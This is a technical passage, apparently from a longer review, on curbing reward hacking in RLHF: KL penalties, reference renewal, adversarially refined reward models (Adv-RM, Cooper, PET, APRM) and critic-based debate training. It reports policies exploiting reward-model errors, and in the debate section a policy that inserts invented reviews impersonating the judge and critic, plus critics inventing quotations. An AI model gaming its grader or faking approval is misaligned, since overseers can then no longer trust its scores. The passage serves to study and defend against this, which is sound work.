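A fixed reference model eventually holds back a policy that has improved. Developers can replace it with a copy of the current policy and continue. For a fixed reward, the effect is easy to work out. Each phase of training multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(*R*/*b*), so after *k* phases that each reach their optimum, the policy is proportional to

*p*_ref(*y*) exp(*k* *R*(*y*) / *b*).

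The result after *k* phases is the optimum for a penalty of strength *b*/*k*, so each renewal weakens the penalty further. At *b* = 0.2, an overscored output that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 rises to 1.5% after one phase and 69% after a second.

The evidence for renewal is still fairly favourable. Ackermann and colleagues report that renewals moved policies into flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate, and improved a policy's summaries of online posts. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular renewals closed the performance gap between penalised and unpenalised asynchronous training. Real phases are short and stop well before the optimum, which probably explains why renewal does less harm than the formula allows.

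In a game, the payoffs change between phases, so *kR* becomes the sum of the payoffs against each successive opponent. Old opponents therefore still have some influence on the player, even if nobody stores them. However, nothing then pulls the players back to a fixed point, so they can start chasing each other again, which the penalty had damped.

It makes sense to update the reference model only to a checkpoint that passes the tests for modes and reward errors. If a mode has shrunk from 50% to 1% of outputs by then, the new reference model will also produce it 1% of the time, and the penalty will discourage the model being trained from returning to 50%.

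### Early stopping and hard limits

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with *d*(α − β ln *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The gain peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at *d* = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. Without a penalty, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that peaks at step 200 may have lost all its gain by about step 540.

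A safe divergence for one method is little guide to what is safe for another. Best-of-*n* sampling has a divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 5.9 for *n* = 1,000, and reinforcement learning diverged far more for a similar amount of optimisation. It is better to save checkpoints and choose among them with an independent grader. In a game, stopping one player's training leaves the other with a static opponent, so developers should use a transfer table to choose a pair of checkpoints.

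One kind of hard limit is PPO's restriction on how much a single update can change the policy. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far, since many small updates can add up to a large change. Gao and colleagues noticed that this restriction seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

The other kind sets a ceiling and adjusts the penalty to enforce it. Beigi and colleagues use such a rule for the part of the reward that comes from exploits, and the same rule works for divergence:

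*b* ← max(0, *b* + *s* (measured divergence − ceiling)).

If the ceiling is 10, the measured divergence is 14 and *s* = 0.001, the strength rises by 0.004. It falls again once the divergence drops below the ceiling. The average divergence can be 10 even when a few prompts are at 100, so the log should also include the highest values.

| Tool | What to set | What to watch | Signs of too little restraint | Signs of too much |
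|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | About 0.01 to begin with, for rewards between 0 and 1 | Divergence, independent accuracy, number of modes | Reward rises while accuracy or the number of modes falls | Reward stays flat and outputs still resemble the reference model's |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 or less | Token entropy, length, raw text | Entropy near zero while some attempts still fail | Garbled text, mixed languages |
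| Reference renewal | An interval, plus tests that the checkpoint must pass | Divergence from the original model as well as the current reference | Drift from the original speeds up after each renewal | Progress stalls at a constant divergence |
| Early stopping | A rule for choosing checkpoints | Independent accuracy | The best checkpoint lies far behind the last | Accuracy was still rising at the end |
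| Hard limit | A ceiling on divergence, or on change per update | The adjusted penalty, the share of updates cut short | The limit never takes effect while accuracy falls | The penalty keeps climbing and the reward stops improving |

### Regularised preference games

Some games build the penalty into the definition of the equilibrium. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, a 2024 method that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* cites in support of its own convergence argument, two policies answer the same prompt and a model predicts which answer people would prefer. Each policy maximises its probability of winning, minus a KL penalty. At the equilibrium, each response has a probability proportional to

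*p*_ref(*y*) exp(*W*(*y*)/*b*),

where *W*(*y*) is the probability that *y* beats a response drawn from the equilibrium policy itself.

Training models against each other can protect variety when preferences run in a circle. Suppose people prefer style A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. A policy that settled on A would lose to C in 70% of comparisons, so if the reference model uses all three styles equally, the equilibrium does too. A reward model gives each style a single score, so it can't represent the circle, and any small error in those scores makes one style appear the best.

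The protection disappears when one answer beats all the others. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A's probability of winning is 0.1 higher than B's whatever mix the opponent plays. At *b* = 0.02, two answers that start out equally common end up at 99.3% and 0.7%, just as they would with fixed rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

### Optimistic updates

Players can also damp a chase by anticipating each other. In an ordinary update, each player follows its current gradient. An *optimistic* update assumes that the gradient will change again as it changed last time:

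*z*_new = *z* − η (2*F*(*z*) − *F*(*z*_old)).

Here *z* holds both players' weights, *z*_old is its previous value, *F* is the gradient of each player's loss with respect to its own weights, and η is the learning rate. In the two-trick game, with the same step size as before and no penalty, the gap grows from 10 points to 11, then shrinks to 2.4 by the tenth round. The players approach the true equilibrium rather than one shifted by a reference model.

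The method stores one extra gradient, about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. It is also sensitive to step size, and with steps twice as large, optimistic updates in the same game spiral outwards faster than ordinary ones. Each update is noisier too. If the errors in successive gradients are independent, the combination has five times the variance of a single gradient, although most of the extra noise cancels at the next update.

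*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* combines optimistic updates with KL and entropy terms. Removing the optimistic updates lowered the accuracy of a solver guided by the trained reward model from 85.2% to 79.2%. Removing only the entropy term lowered it to 80.9%, and removing both lowered it to 78.4%. These losses are sizeable, but they don't show whether the generator's errors became less varied.

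### Testing the claim that regularisation rules out collapse

In the same paper, the generator inserts errors into solution steps and the reward model is trained to detect them. The paper makes the stronger theoretical claim that, with KL and entropy terms in both players' objectives, the generator cannot collapse and optimistic updates converge to a unique Nash equilibrium.

As an earlier section showed, the argument against collapse guarantees only that no output's probability falls to zero. Under the paper's own settings, outputs can still collapse almost completely. Both terms have a strength of 0.01, and combining them gives an optimum proportional to √*p*_ref(*y*) exp(*V*(*y*)/0.02), where *V*(*y*) is the expected payoff. The payoff is 1 for an error that fools the reward model and 0 for one it catches. Suppose two kinds of error start out equally common, and one succeeds 9.2 percentage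 points more often. At the optimum, that kind makes up 99% of the generator's output, and the effective number of modes is 1.06.

The reward model may learn to catch the dominant kind of output, which would allow the other kind to become more common. The variety would then depend on the reward model's learning and not on the penalty alone.

The convergence argument has a gap. The penalties make each player's objective strongly concave in that player's own strategy, so each player has a single best response to any fixed opponent. It does not follow that the game as a whole is *strongly monotone*, a condition under which there is only one equilibrium and suitable methods converge to it. Concavity in a player's own strategy does not limit how the players affect each other.

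A small example shows what is missing. Let player 1 choose a number *x* and player 2 a number *y*, with payoffs

*Axy* − (*t*/2)*x*² and *Bxy* − (*t*/2)*y*².

The slopes *A* and *B* say how strongly each player's incentive depends on the other's choice, and *t* is the strength of a quadratic penalty. Each payoff is concave in the player's own number for any positive *t*. The gradients of the two losses are *tx* − *Ay* and *ty* − *Bx*. If the players' choices change by *u* and *v*, strong monotonicity requires

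*t*(*u*² + *v*²) − (*A* + *B*)*uv*

to be positive for every change other than zero. Since *uv* can be as large as half of *u*² + *v*², in either direction, this holds only if *t* is greater than |*A* + *B*|/2. In a zero-sum game *B* = −*A*, so any positive penalty will do. In a general-sum game the penalty has to be strong enough.

If the regularisation is too weak, collapse can itself be an equilibrium. Suppose both players choose between the same two modes and do better when they match, with *x* and *y* as their distances from a 50:50 split and *A* = *B* = 1. If a KL penalty of strength 0.1 towards 50:50 replaces the quadratic penalty, the game has three equilibria. Both players split evenly in one, and both put 99.3% on the same mode in the other two. A small disturbance of the even split sends them towards one of the narrow equilibria, although every output keeps a positive probability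 throughout. The narrow equilibria disappear only when the strength exceeds 0.25.

The paper's generator and reward model have opposing interests, but their game is not zero-sum either. In a simplified version, each makes one choice. The generator plants an error or leaves the step correct, and the reward model accepts or rejects the step without being able to tell which the generator did. The reward model earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and the generator gets −1 for a correct step. With the choices expressed as probabilities, the slopes are 1 for the generator and −4 for the reward model, so *t* would have to exceed 1.5. At an even split, the paper's two terms together supply only 0.08.

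This refutes the proof as written, but convergence may still be possible. In this reduced game, the two slopes have opposite signs, so dividing the reward model's whole objective by four makes the interaction zero-sum and restores monotonicity. The full game has far more choices, and a single rescaling may not work for all of them. The paper also includes the caveat that even if an equilibrium between strategies exists, gradient training may not find weights that produce it.

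Developers can check for multiple equilibria by repeating a run from starting models with different mixes of modes, keeping the reference model and penalties the same. If the runs settle on different dominant modes, the penalties do not determine a single equilibrium, and each run's final mix depends partly on its starting mix.

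## Refining the reward model during training

Regularisation limits how far a policy can exploit errors in its reward model, but does not fix them. Developers can also correct the reward model during training so that it stops rewarding a known exploit. Unlike a stronger KL penalty, this does not weaken the effect of the true reward.

### The procedure

One round of refinement goes as follows:

1. Pause training and sample outputs from the current policy.
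2. Pick out the ones that the reward model probably scores too high.
3. Get labels for them from a source that doesn't share the reward model's errors.
4. Retrain the reward model on the new labels together with its old data.
5. Test the new reward model and resume training the policy.

The outputs in step 1 have to come from the current policy, because a set collected a thousand updates earlier may not contain the current exploit. The prompts, the temperature and, in a game, the opponent should be the same as in the training run.

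No measure reliably identifies overscored outputs for step 2, since a developer who had one would use it as the reward. A common substitute is disagreement between two reward models trained on different data or from different random seeds. Both models score each output, and the developer looks for outputs that one rates far above the other. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this method, using a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary outputs (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation (−0.70) among outputs that an adversary had produced to cause disagreement. So an output that causes a large disagreement is worth labelling, but ranking ordinary outputs by small disagreements is little better than choosing at random.

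Two reward models can also make the same mistake, so it makes sense to use some of the labels, perhaps a fifth, on outputs chosen at random. These labels also show how often the reward model errs overall, which can't be measured from suspicious outputs alone.

The labels in step 3 can come from a program, from people or from a judge from a different model family. Having two sources label the same hundred outputs first takes little effort and helps guard against a labeller that mistakes the exploit for good output, since its labels would train the reward model to score the exploit even higher. The source of the labels should not also measure the policy's progress. If one judge did both, the score might rise only because the reward model had learned that judge's mistakes.

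In step 4, a reward model that trains only on the new labels may lose much of what it learned earlier, so the old data has to stay in the training set. The reward model can also overcorrect. Suppose 250 of the new labels reject answers that end with "the proof is complete" but prove nothing, and no correct answer in the data contains that phrase. The reward model can then fit its data by penalising the phrase. The policy will drop the phrase and continue to omit proofs, while real proofs that use the phrase will lose reward. Adding correct answers that contain the phrase removes this shortcut.

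Resuming training in step 5 can go wrong in two ways. If the new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely as the old one, the KL penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward. Rescaling the new scores to match the old mean and standard deviation on a fixed set of outputs prevents this. A policy that has collapsed onto the exploit may also be unable to learn from the correction, because if all eight answers in a group use the exploit, they all get the same low score and the policy learns nothing from them. Training should then resume from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

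### Spreading the labels over modes

A collapsed policy is a poor source of outputs to label. If 70% of 1,000 sampled outputs share a mode, 700 of the labels give the reward model much the same information. Sorting the outputs into modes first and labelling a similar number from each is better.

Suppose the policy has four modes, and the reward model overscores half of the outputs in each. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, of the measured share of overscored outputs:

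| Mode's share of outputs | Labels if chosen at random | Standard error | Labels if spread evenly | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700 | 1.9 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 200 | 3.5 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 9% | 90 | 5.3 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 15.8 | 250 | 3.2 |

Moving 450 labels away from the largest mode reduces precision there only slightly and makes the measurement for the rarest mode usable. Finding 250 outputs of a mode with a 1% share takes about 25,000 samples, but generating and sorting these samples usually costs far less than having people label them.

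If developers sample the same number of outputs from each mode, they need to weight each mode's error rate by its share of all outputs to estimate the overall error rate correctly. Suppose the largest of four modes contains 70% of outputs, and the reward model overscores 90% of outputs in that mode and 10% in each of the others. The overall error rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, but the unweighted average across the four modes is 30%.

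Some of the outputs should also come from saved checkpoints, since the current policy may no longer produce a good mode that the reward model scores too low. Without examples of that mode, the training data doesn't push the reward model to score it higher, so the reward doesn't push the policy back towards it.

This advice is inferred from sampling arithmetic, not from an experiment that compared the two ways of choosing labels. The nearest evidence comes from Bukharin and colleagues, who added different numbers of adversarial examples to a reward model's training data. They found that about 1,000 worked best and that adding more made the resulting policies worse. They suspect the examples were so alike that the reward model overfitted to them.

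### An adversary that searches for errors

Those examples came from Adv-RM, a method that trains a separate model to find a reward model's errors before the policy does. The adversary starts as a copy of the ordinary policy and earns

*R*₁ − λ*R*₂,

where *R*₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and *R*₂ is the score from a second reward model. It earns this only if *R*₁ is above the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt, and any other answer earns less.

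Bukharin and colleagues used values of λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10 and both scores in standard deviations from the mean, an answer that scores 2 on the first model and −3 on the second receives a reward of 32, while an answer that scores 2 on both receives −18. The large weight matters because two reward models can give a good answer different high scores, and such an answer is not useful as an example of an error. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the adversary's success rate on their stricter test fell from 93% to 16%.

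Next, they keep only answers that score above the average for ordinary answers on the first model and cause an unusually large disagreement. Each becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair, with an above-average ordinary answer as the preferred one. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the attack on it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

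The adversary also beat three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the models. These examples suggest that an adversary may itself collapse onto one weakness per target, which would explain why a thousand of its answers were enough.

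Adv-RM labels its pairs automatically, assuming that the adversary's answer is worse. For the largest model, annotators did not confirm this assumption in about a fifth of the attacks, so some automatic labels are probably wrong.

Policies trained with the improved reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained ordinarily. Their best scores were only slightly higher, so the gain was mostly in stability. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, too small a rise to have suggested the difference in stability. With two rounds, the process took 672 processor hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

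RRM, a method that needs less compute, adds training pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an answer written for a different prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong competitor to Adv-RM, though less stable, and note that developers can combine the two.

### Ensembles

Developers can also use several reward models at once and train on their average score, or on the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This helps if the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example, a reward model scored an output 1.0 too high, and that output occurred once in 10,000 responses. If only one of four reward models makes this error, the average score is only 0.25 too high. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the output then makes up about 0.1% of the optimal policy's responses instead of 69%. Subtracting one standard deviation (0.43) changes the error to −0.18, so the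 policy would avoid the output.

If all four models overscore the output by 1.0, the average is wrong by 1.0, the standard deviation is zero and the output takes 69% after all. Models trained on the same preferences often share such errors, such as scoring familiar text too highly. According to earlier work that Bukharin and colleagues cite, ensembles can slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. In their own tests, Adv-RM did at least as well as both kinds of ensemble. But Adv-RM also misses shared errors, because its adversary gets no reward for an answer that both reward models overscore.

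An ensemble needs no new labels, but all its members have to run. Four models with 8 billion parameters each take about 64 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter.

### Updating both models at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and then the reward model in every training step, rather than waiting for an exploit to appear. It uses mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's response as input, and estimates whether the response is correct.

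Updating the reward model starts with one of the policy's responses that a rule-based checker accepts. Another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong. The reward model then trains to score the original response above the rewritten one.

The checker suits this purpose because it seldom accepts a wrong answer. In a test, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct, but there were 549 correct responses in all. It missed the rest mostly because it could not parse answers in unusual formats. Hong and colleagues therefore use it for positive examples and score everything else with the reward model. The wrong response is a rewritten version of the right one, so the two share much of their style, which reduces the risk of overcorrection.

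They trained two small models and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.9% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, but the five scores behind that figure average 29.2%.)

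Updating the reward model prevented a disastrous failure, but it beat using the checker as the reward by only about half a point. The method therefore makes most sense where a checker misses many correct answers.

It is less clear why the updates worked. The negative examples were made by rewriting correct answers, not taken from the exploits that the policy was finding. If none of the policy's sixteen responses to a prompt passes the checker, that prompt provides no pair, so a policy that had fully collapsed onto wrong answers would stop the reward model's updates. *Cooper* therefore seems better at preventing such a collapse than at repairing it.

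### Making the reward model cautious beforehand

Two further methods strengthen the reward model before the policy trains on it, and neither needs new human labels. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a reward model should give low scores to outputs it has little evidence about. Their method, PET, samples 64 responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the reward model to reduce

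(score of the best response − score of a reference response) + β × (error on the human comparisons).

The first part lowers the scores of whichever responses currently score highest. The second part counteracts this when the human comparisons support a high score. Overscored responses usually lack that support, so their scores fall.

They tested PET on summaries of online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives the share of comparisons that the policy won, with its KL divergence from the starting policy in brackets:

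| | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| With a KL penalty | 40.2% (9.2) | 36.0% (11.6) |
| Without a KL penalty | 7.2% (192.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

PET made the KL penalty unnecessary, but its best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary training with a penalty. The gain was larger in continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3% against 91.8%. That score measures only how positive the text is, so a policy that ended every review with the same positive sentence would do well on it.

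Pessimism could reduce variety. PET can't distinguish an exploit from a good kind of answer that the human comparisons don't cover, so it can lower the scores of both. The theoretical guarantee of Xu and colleagues has the same limit, since it ensures results close to those of a best-of-*n* policy only if the data covers that policy. Anyone who wants to keep rare modes should add comparisons that include them before using this method.

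In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) alter texts in ways that should never raise a score, such as swapping characters, replacing tokens or inserting an unrelated sentence. They penalise the reward model whenever the altered text scores higher than the original, and also train it to withstand small changes to its input embeddings.

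To test a reward model, bad responses were edited for up to 512 steps to find versions that would outscore good ones. Simple character and word edits succeeded 93% of the time against the ordinary reward model and 63% against the one trained on all the alterations together. When a language model proposed plausible substitute words, the success rate fell only from 99% to 97%. Training against one kind of alteration often failed to protect against others. For instance, stronger training on embedding disturbances did not make reward models more resistant to inserted sentences. Patching only the latest exploit will probably leave a reward model open to others.

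Policies trained with the hardened reward models drifted less from the reference model, measured by KL divergence per token, and a separate judge slightly preferred their answers. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained with the moderately hardened model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. A more strongly hardened model gave comparable policies, even though it fitted held-out human preferences worse than the ordinary reward model did.

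### A game between an error generator and a reward model

APRM, the method in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, keeps the search for errors going throughout the reward model's training. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution to contain an error, and the reward model judges the result in the context of the problem and the solution so far. The payoffs are:

| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator earns | Reward model earns |
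|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator is rewarded only when the reward model accepts one of its errors. If the reward model were trained only on errors, it could get the maximum reward by rejecting everything. Half of the steps it is trained on are therefore "gold" steps from the worked solutions, which lowers the average reward for rejecting everything to 0.

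The other half are errors from the current generator and its earlier versions. Replaying the older errors keeps the reward model from forgetting those that the generator no longer makes. The generator and the reward model both start from Llama-3.1-8B and take turns training, with one frozen while the other gets five updates.

The errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, the task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on a die whose faces change after the first roll. After 500 steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it worked out the probability correctly for each of two cases but took their plain average, 1/4, even though the cases were not equally likely. The correct answer was 2/9.

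### How large APRM's gains are

To test the reward model, the researchers had it choose among up to five candidates for each step as four larger models solved mathematics problems. They claim an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier process reward model in their comparison, and of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data.

Their own results table supports smaller gains. The unweighted average over the four models and five benchmarks is 2.3 points higher than for ReST-MCTS. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the gains are 3.1 points on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench. Part of the discrepancy may come from one model, for which the printed averages differ by 12.6 points. No weighting of the benchmarks could produce that difference, because no single benchmark differs by more than 6.4 points.

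On MATH500, which resembles the training data, APRM never beat ReST-MCTS. Its advantage is therefore on unfamiliar problems, where a reward model for reinforcement learning most needs to be reliable.

The researchers also used the finished reward model to train Gemma-3-12B with GRPO, alongside a reward for correct final answers:

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% |
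| Final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| With ReST-MCTS | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| With APRM | 86.8% | 58.6% |

These substantial gains are the more relevant ones for someone training a policy. But the reward is the sum of the reward model's probabilities for all steps, which favours long solutions. Ten steps rated 60% likely to be correct give a total reward of 6, while five steps rated 95% likely give 4.75. Averaging over steps would weaken this incentive, although a policy could still raise its average by adding trivial steps.

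### Where APRM's labels come from

APRM uses a set of heuristics to decide whether each step generated in the game is really wrong. First, the new step has to resemble the gold step without copying it. It must be between half and twice its length, have an embedding similarity between 0.5 and 0.9, and change at most 35% of the characters. Programs then check whether the two steps are algebraically or numerically equivalent, and look for illegal operations, misused theorems and inconsistent units.

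Such checks can reject true statements and accept invalid reasoning. If the gold step calculates a rectangle's area and the generator correctly calculates its perimeter, the check may count the generator's step as an error because the numbers differ. If the generator reaches the gold number by invalid reasoning, the check may count the step as correct. The reward model then learns from these wrong labels. They would also allow the reward hacking that refinement is meant to prevent, because the generator earns +1 for any true statement that the heuristics reject and the reward model accepts.

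The labels can't be mostly wrong, because the reward model agreed with human annotators on a separate set of steps more often than its competitors did. But the paper gives no error rate for the heuristics. The published rules may also differ from the ones used, since the late example about the die is nearly twice as long as the correct step and seems to break the limit on changed characters. Having people check a few hundred steps across different kinds of error would show how far to trust the labels.

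The heuristics and the generator also limit which errors the reward model learns to catch. It often accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using a test for alternating series on a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. The researchers suspect that the generator seldom managed to produce such errors. A larger generator helped more than a larger reward model, which they attribute to a broader range of errors. They did not test either explanation by counting the modes among the generator's successful errors.

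### Accuracy, drift and variety

The main results of all these studies concern quality, robustness or drift, and none includes a measure of output diversity. The APRM paper reports accuracy, as do Hong and colleagues. Bukharin and colleagues measured attack success, scores from other reward models and judges' ratings. Xu and colleagues reported win rates and KL divergence, and Tamber and colleagues reported judges' preferences and KL divergence per token.

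KL divergence from a reference model can't replace a count of modes, because a policy can drift further from the reference and still be more varied. Suppose almost all the reference model's outputs are split equally among four modes. A policy that keeps only one of them has a divergence of about ln 4, or 1.4. A policy that spreads its outputs evenly over a thousand new modes, each with a reference probability of one in a million, has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9.

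A better reward model should still prevent collapses in which an overscored output crowds out the rest. It cannot prevent a collapse onto one of several equally good answers, which can happen even when the reward is correct.

### When both models change and neither improves

A reward model that is updated during training can repeat the same cycle with the policy, as an attacker and a defender can. If the reward model stops rejecting old exploits as it learns to reject new ones, the policy can return to the old ones, and neither model improves. The training log still looks healthy because the reward falls after every correction and then recovers.

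Here is an invented example. After each round, developers test the reward model on the newest exploits and on those from the first round, and an independent grader marks the policy's answers to held-out problems:

| Round | Newest exploits caught | First-round exploits caught | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 52% |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 90% | 25% | 52% |

The reward model looks reliable when judged only on the newest exploits. The next column shows that it is forgetting the old ones, which replaying old negatives should fix. If it still caught 90% of the old exploits while the policy's accuracy stayed at 52%, replay would not solve the problem. The policy might be finding new exploits faster than the labels arrive, or the problems might be too hard for it.

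*Cooper* reports a case in which such a grader revealed a failure. With the frozen reward model, the average reward rose to nearly 1.0, while accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58% to below 52% at around step 120. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The reward level alone would have been weak evidence, because training on pairs fixes only the difference between two scores, so all scores can drift up or down together.

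Hong and colleagues also found that the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed close to 89.7%. This rules out severe forgetting, but it doesn't show that the reward model was accurate on the policy's latest outputs, which the benchmark does not contain. To check that, developers need to compare the reward model's marks on the current policy's outputs with the independent grader's.

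A held-out grader loses its value if developers use it too often to make choices. Suppose they compare twenty equally good checkpoints on 200 problems each, and about half of the answers are right. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so if the sampling errors are independent, the highest score will be about 6.6 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a second set of problems, unused until then, gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

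## Adding a critic that argues before the judge

Developers who refine a reward model have to keep retraining it as the policy finds new exploits. They can instead leave the judge frozen and train a critic to point out the flaws in each answer before the judge evaluates it. A weak judge may be unable to find an error in a long solution but able to confirm one that the critic points out. The critic also improves along with the policy, so its critiques get better as the answers get harder to check.

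Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training of this kind in 2018 under the name *debate*. Most experiments since then have tested whether a debate helps a judge choose between given answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent gave no such gain. For training a policy, though, it matters more whether the policy's own answers improve.

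### How DeepMind trained the two players

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained one policy to play both generator and critic. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in a demanding American mathematics contest for school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The setup therefore imitates a future in which an older model supervises a newer one. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

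One training example works as follows:

1. Choose at random whether to train the solution or the critique.
2. To train the critique, first generate one solution and keep it fixed.
3. Sample several responses at the chosen turn and play each debate to its end.
4. Let the judge vote eight times on each debate, which sets both players' rewards.
5. Update the policy only on the responses sampled in step 3.

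Each critique therefore competes with other critiques of the same solution. But each solution is scored with only one critique, so a wrong answer can score well because the critic missed the error. Taking eight votes reduces the random noise in a verdict (the standard error of an evenly split vote falls from 50 percentage points to 18), but it does not reduce a bias that affects all eight.

The generator and critic both reason in private, and the judge sees only what they show it. Because developers keep only the generator's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate, Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

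### Accuracy that lasts

| Source of reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verifier | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of a verifier ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)). This percentage is less certain than the two-point gain because it also depends on a single verifier run. It would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if one point lower.

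The critic's effect after the peak matters more, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training and may stop too late. Without a critic, accuracy and the judge's agreement with the true answers (measured by MCC) both fell after the peak. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and agreement held up for much longer.

In the run without a critic, the judge had begun to reward wrong answers that came with an invented favourable review, as one answer shows. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, in order, during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The policy answered 2⁷, or 128, which counts only which of the first seven letters remain and always puts letter 9 first after lunch.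 The correct total is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it at any point among the others, which gives *k* + 2 possibilities if *k* of the first seven letters remain. The policy then added an imaginary review in which a critic finds no flaws and the judge approves the logic, and the real judge accepted the answer.

About 90% of this policy's outputs contained text impersonating the judge or a critic by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Exploiting a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the same trick works on any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some.

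The comparison doesn't separate the critic's effect from that of slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. The debate policy therefore changed more slowly, which could by itself delay reward hacking. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much of the stability comes from the critic, but the researchers report no such run. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak, though a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak too.

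### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To test a judge that relies more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. They compared three games: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and then a rebuttal from the generator. Each added turn made the judge's verdicts more stable and the generator more accurate. With the rebuttal, the generator's accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched its accuracy under the ordinary judge with a critique alone. Preliminary runs showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal for the ordinary judge.

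In debates before the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. The generator's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. The rebuttals still helped the judge, even though both players argued badly, perhaps because they drew attention back to the mathematics.

Two simpler changes did worse than the ordinary judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the policy learned to exploit it faster. When the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

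### When the critic wins everything

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the generator must write one that survives any attack.

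Invented figures show when a strong critic becomes harmful. Suppose half of the generator's answers are right:

| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Generator's win rate | Extra reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points |
| Helpful | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |
| Bluffing | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 15 points |
| Overwhelming | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

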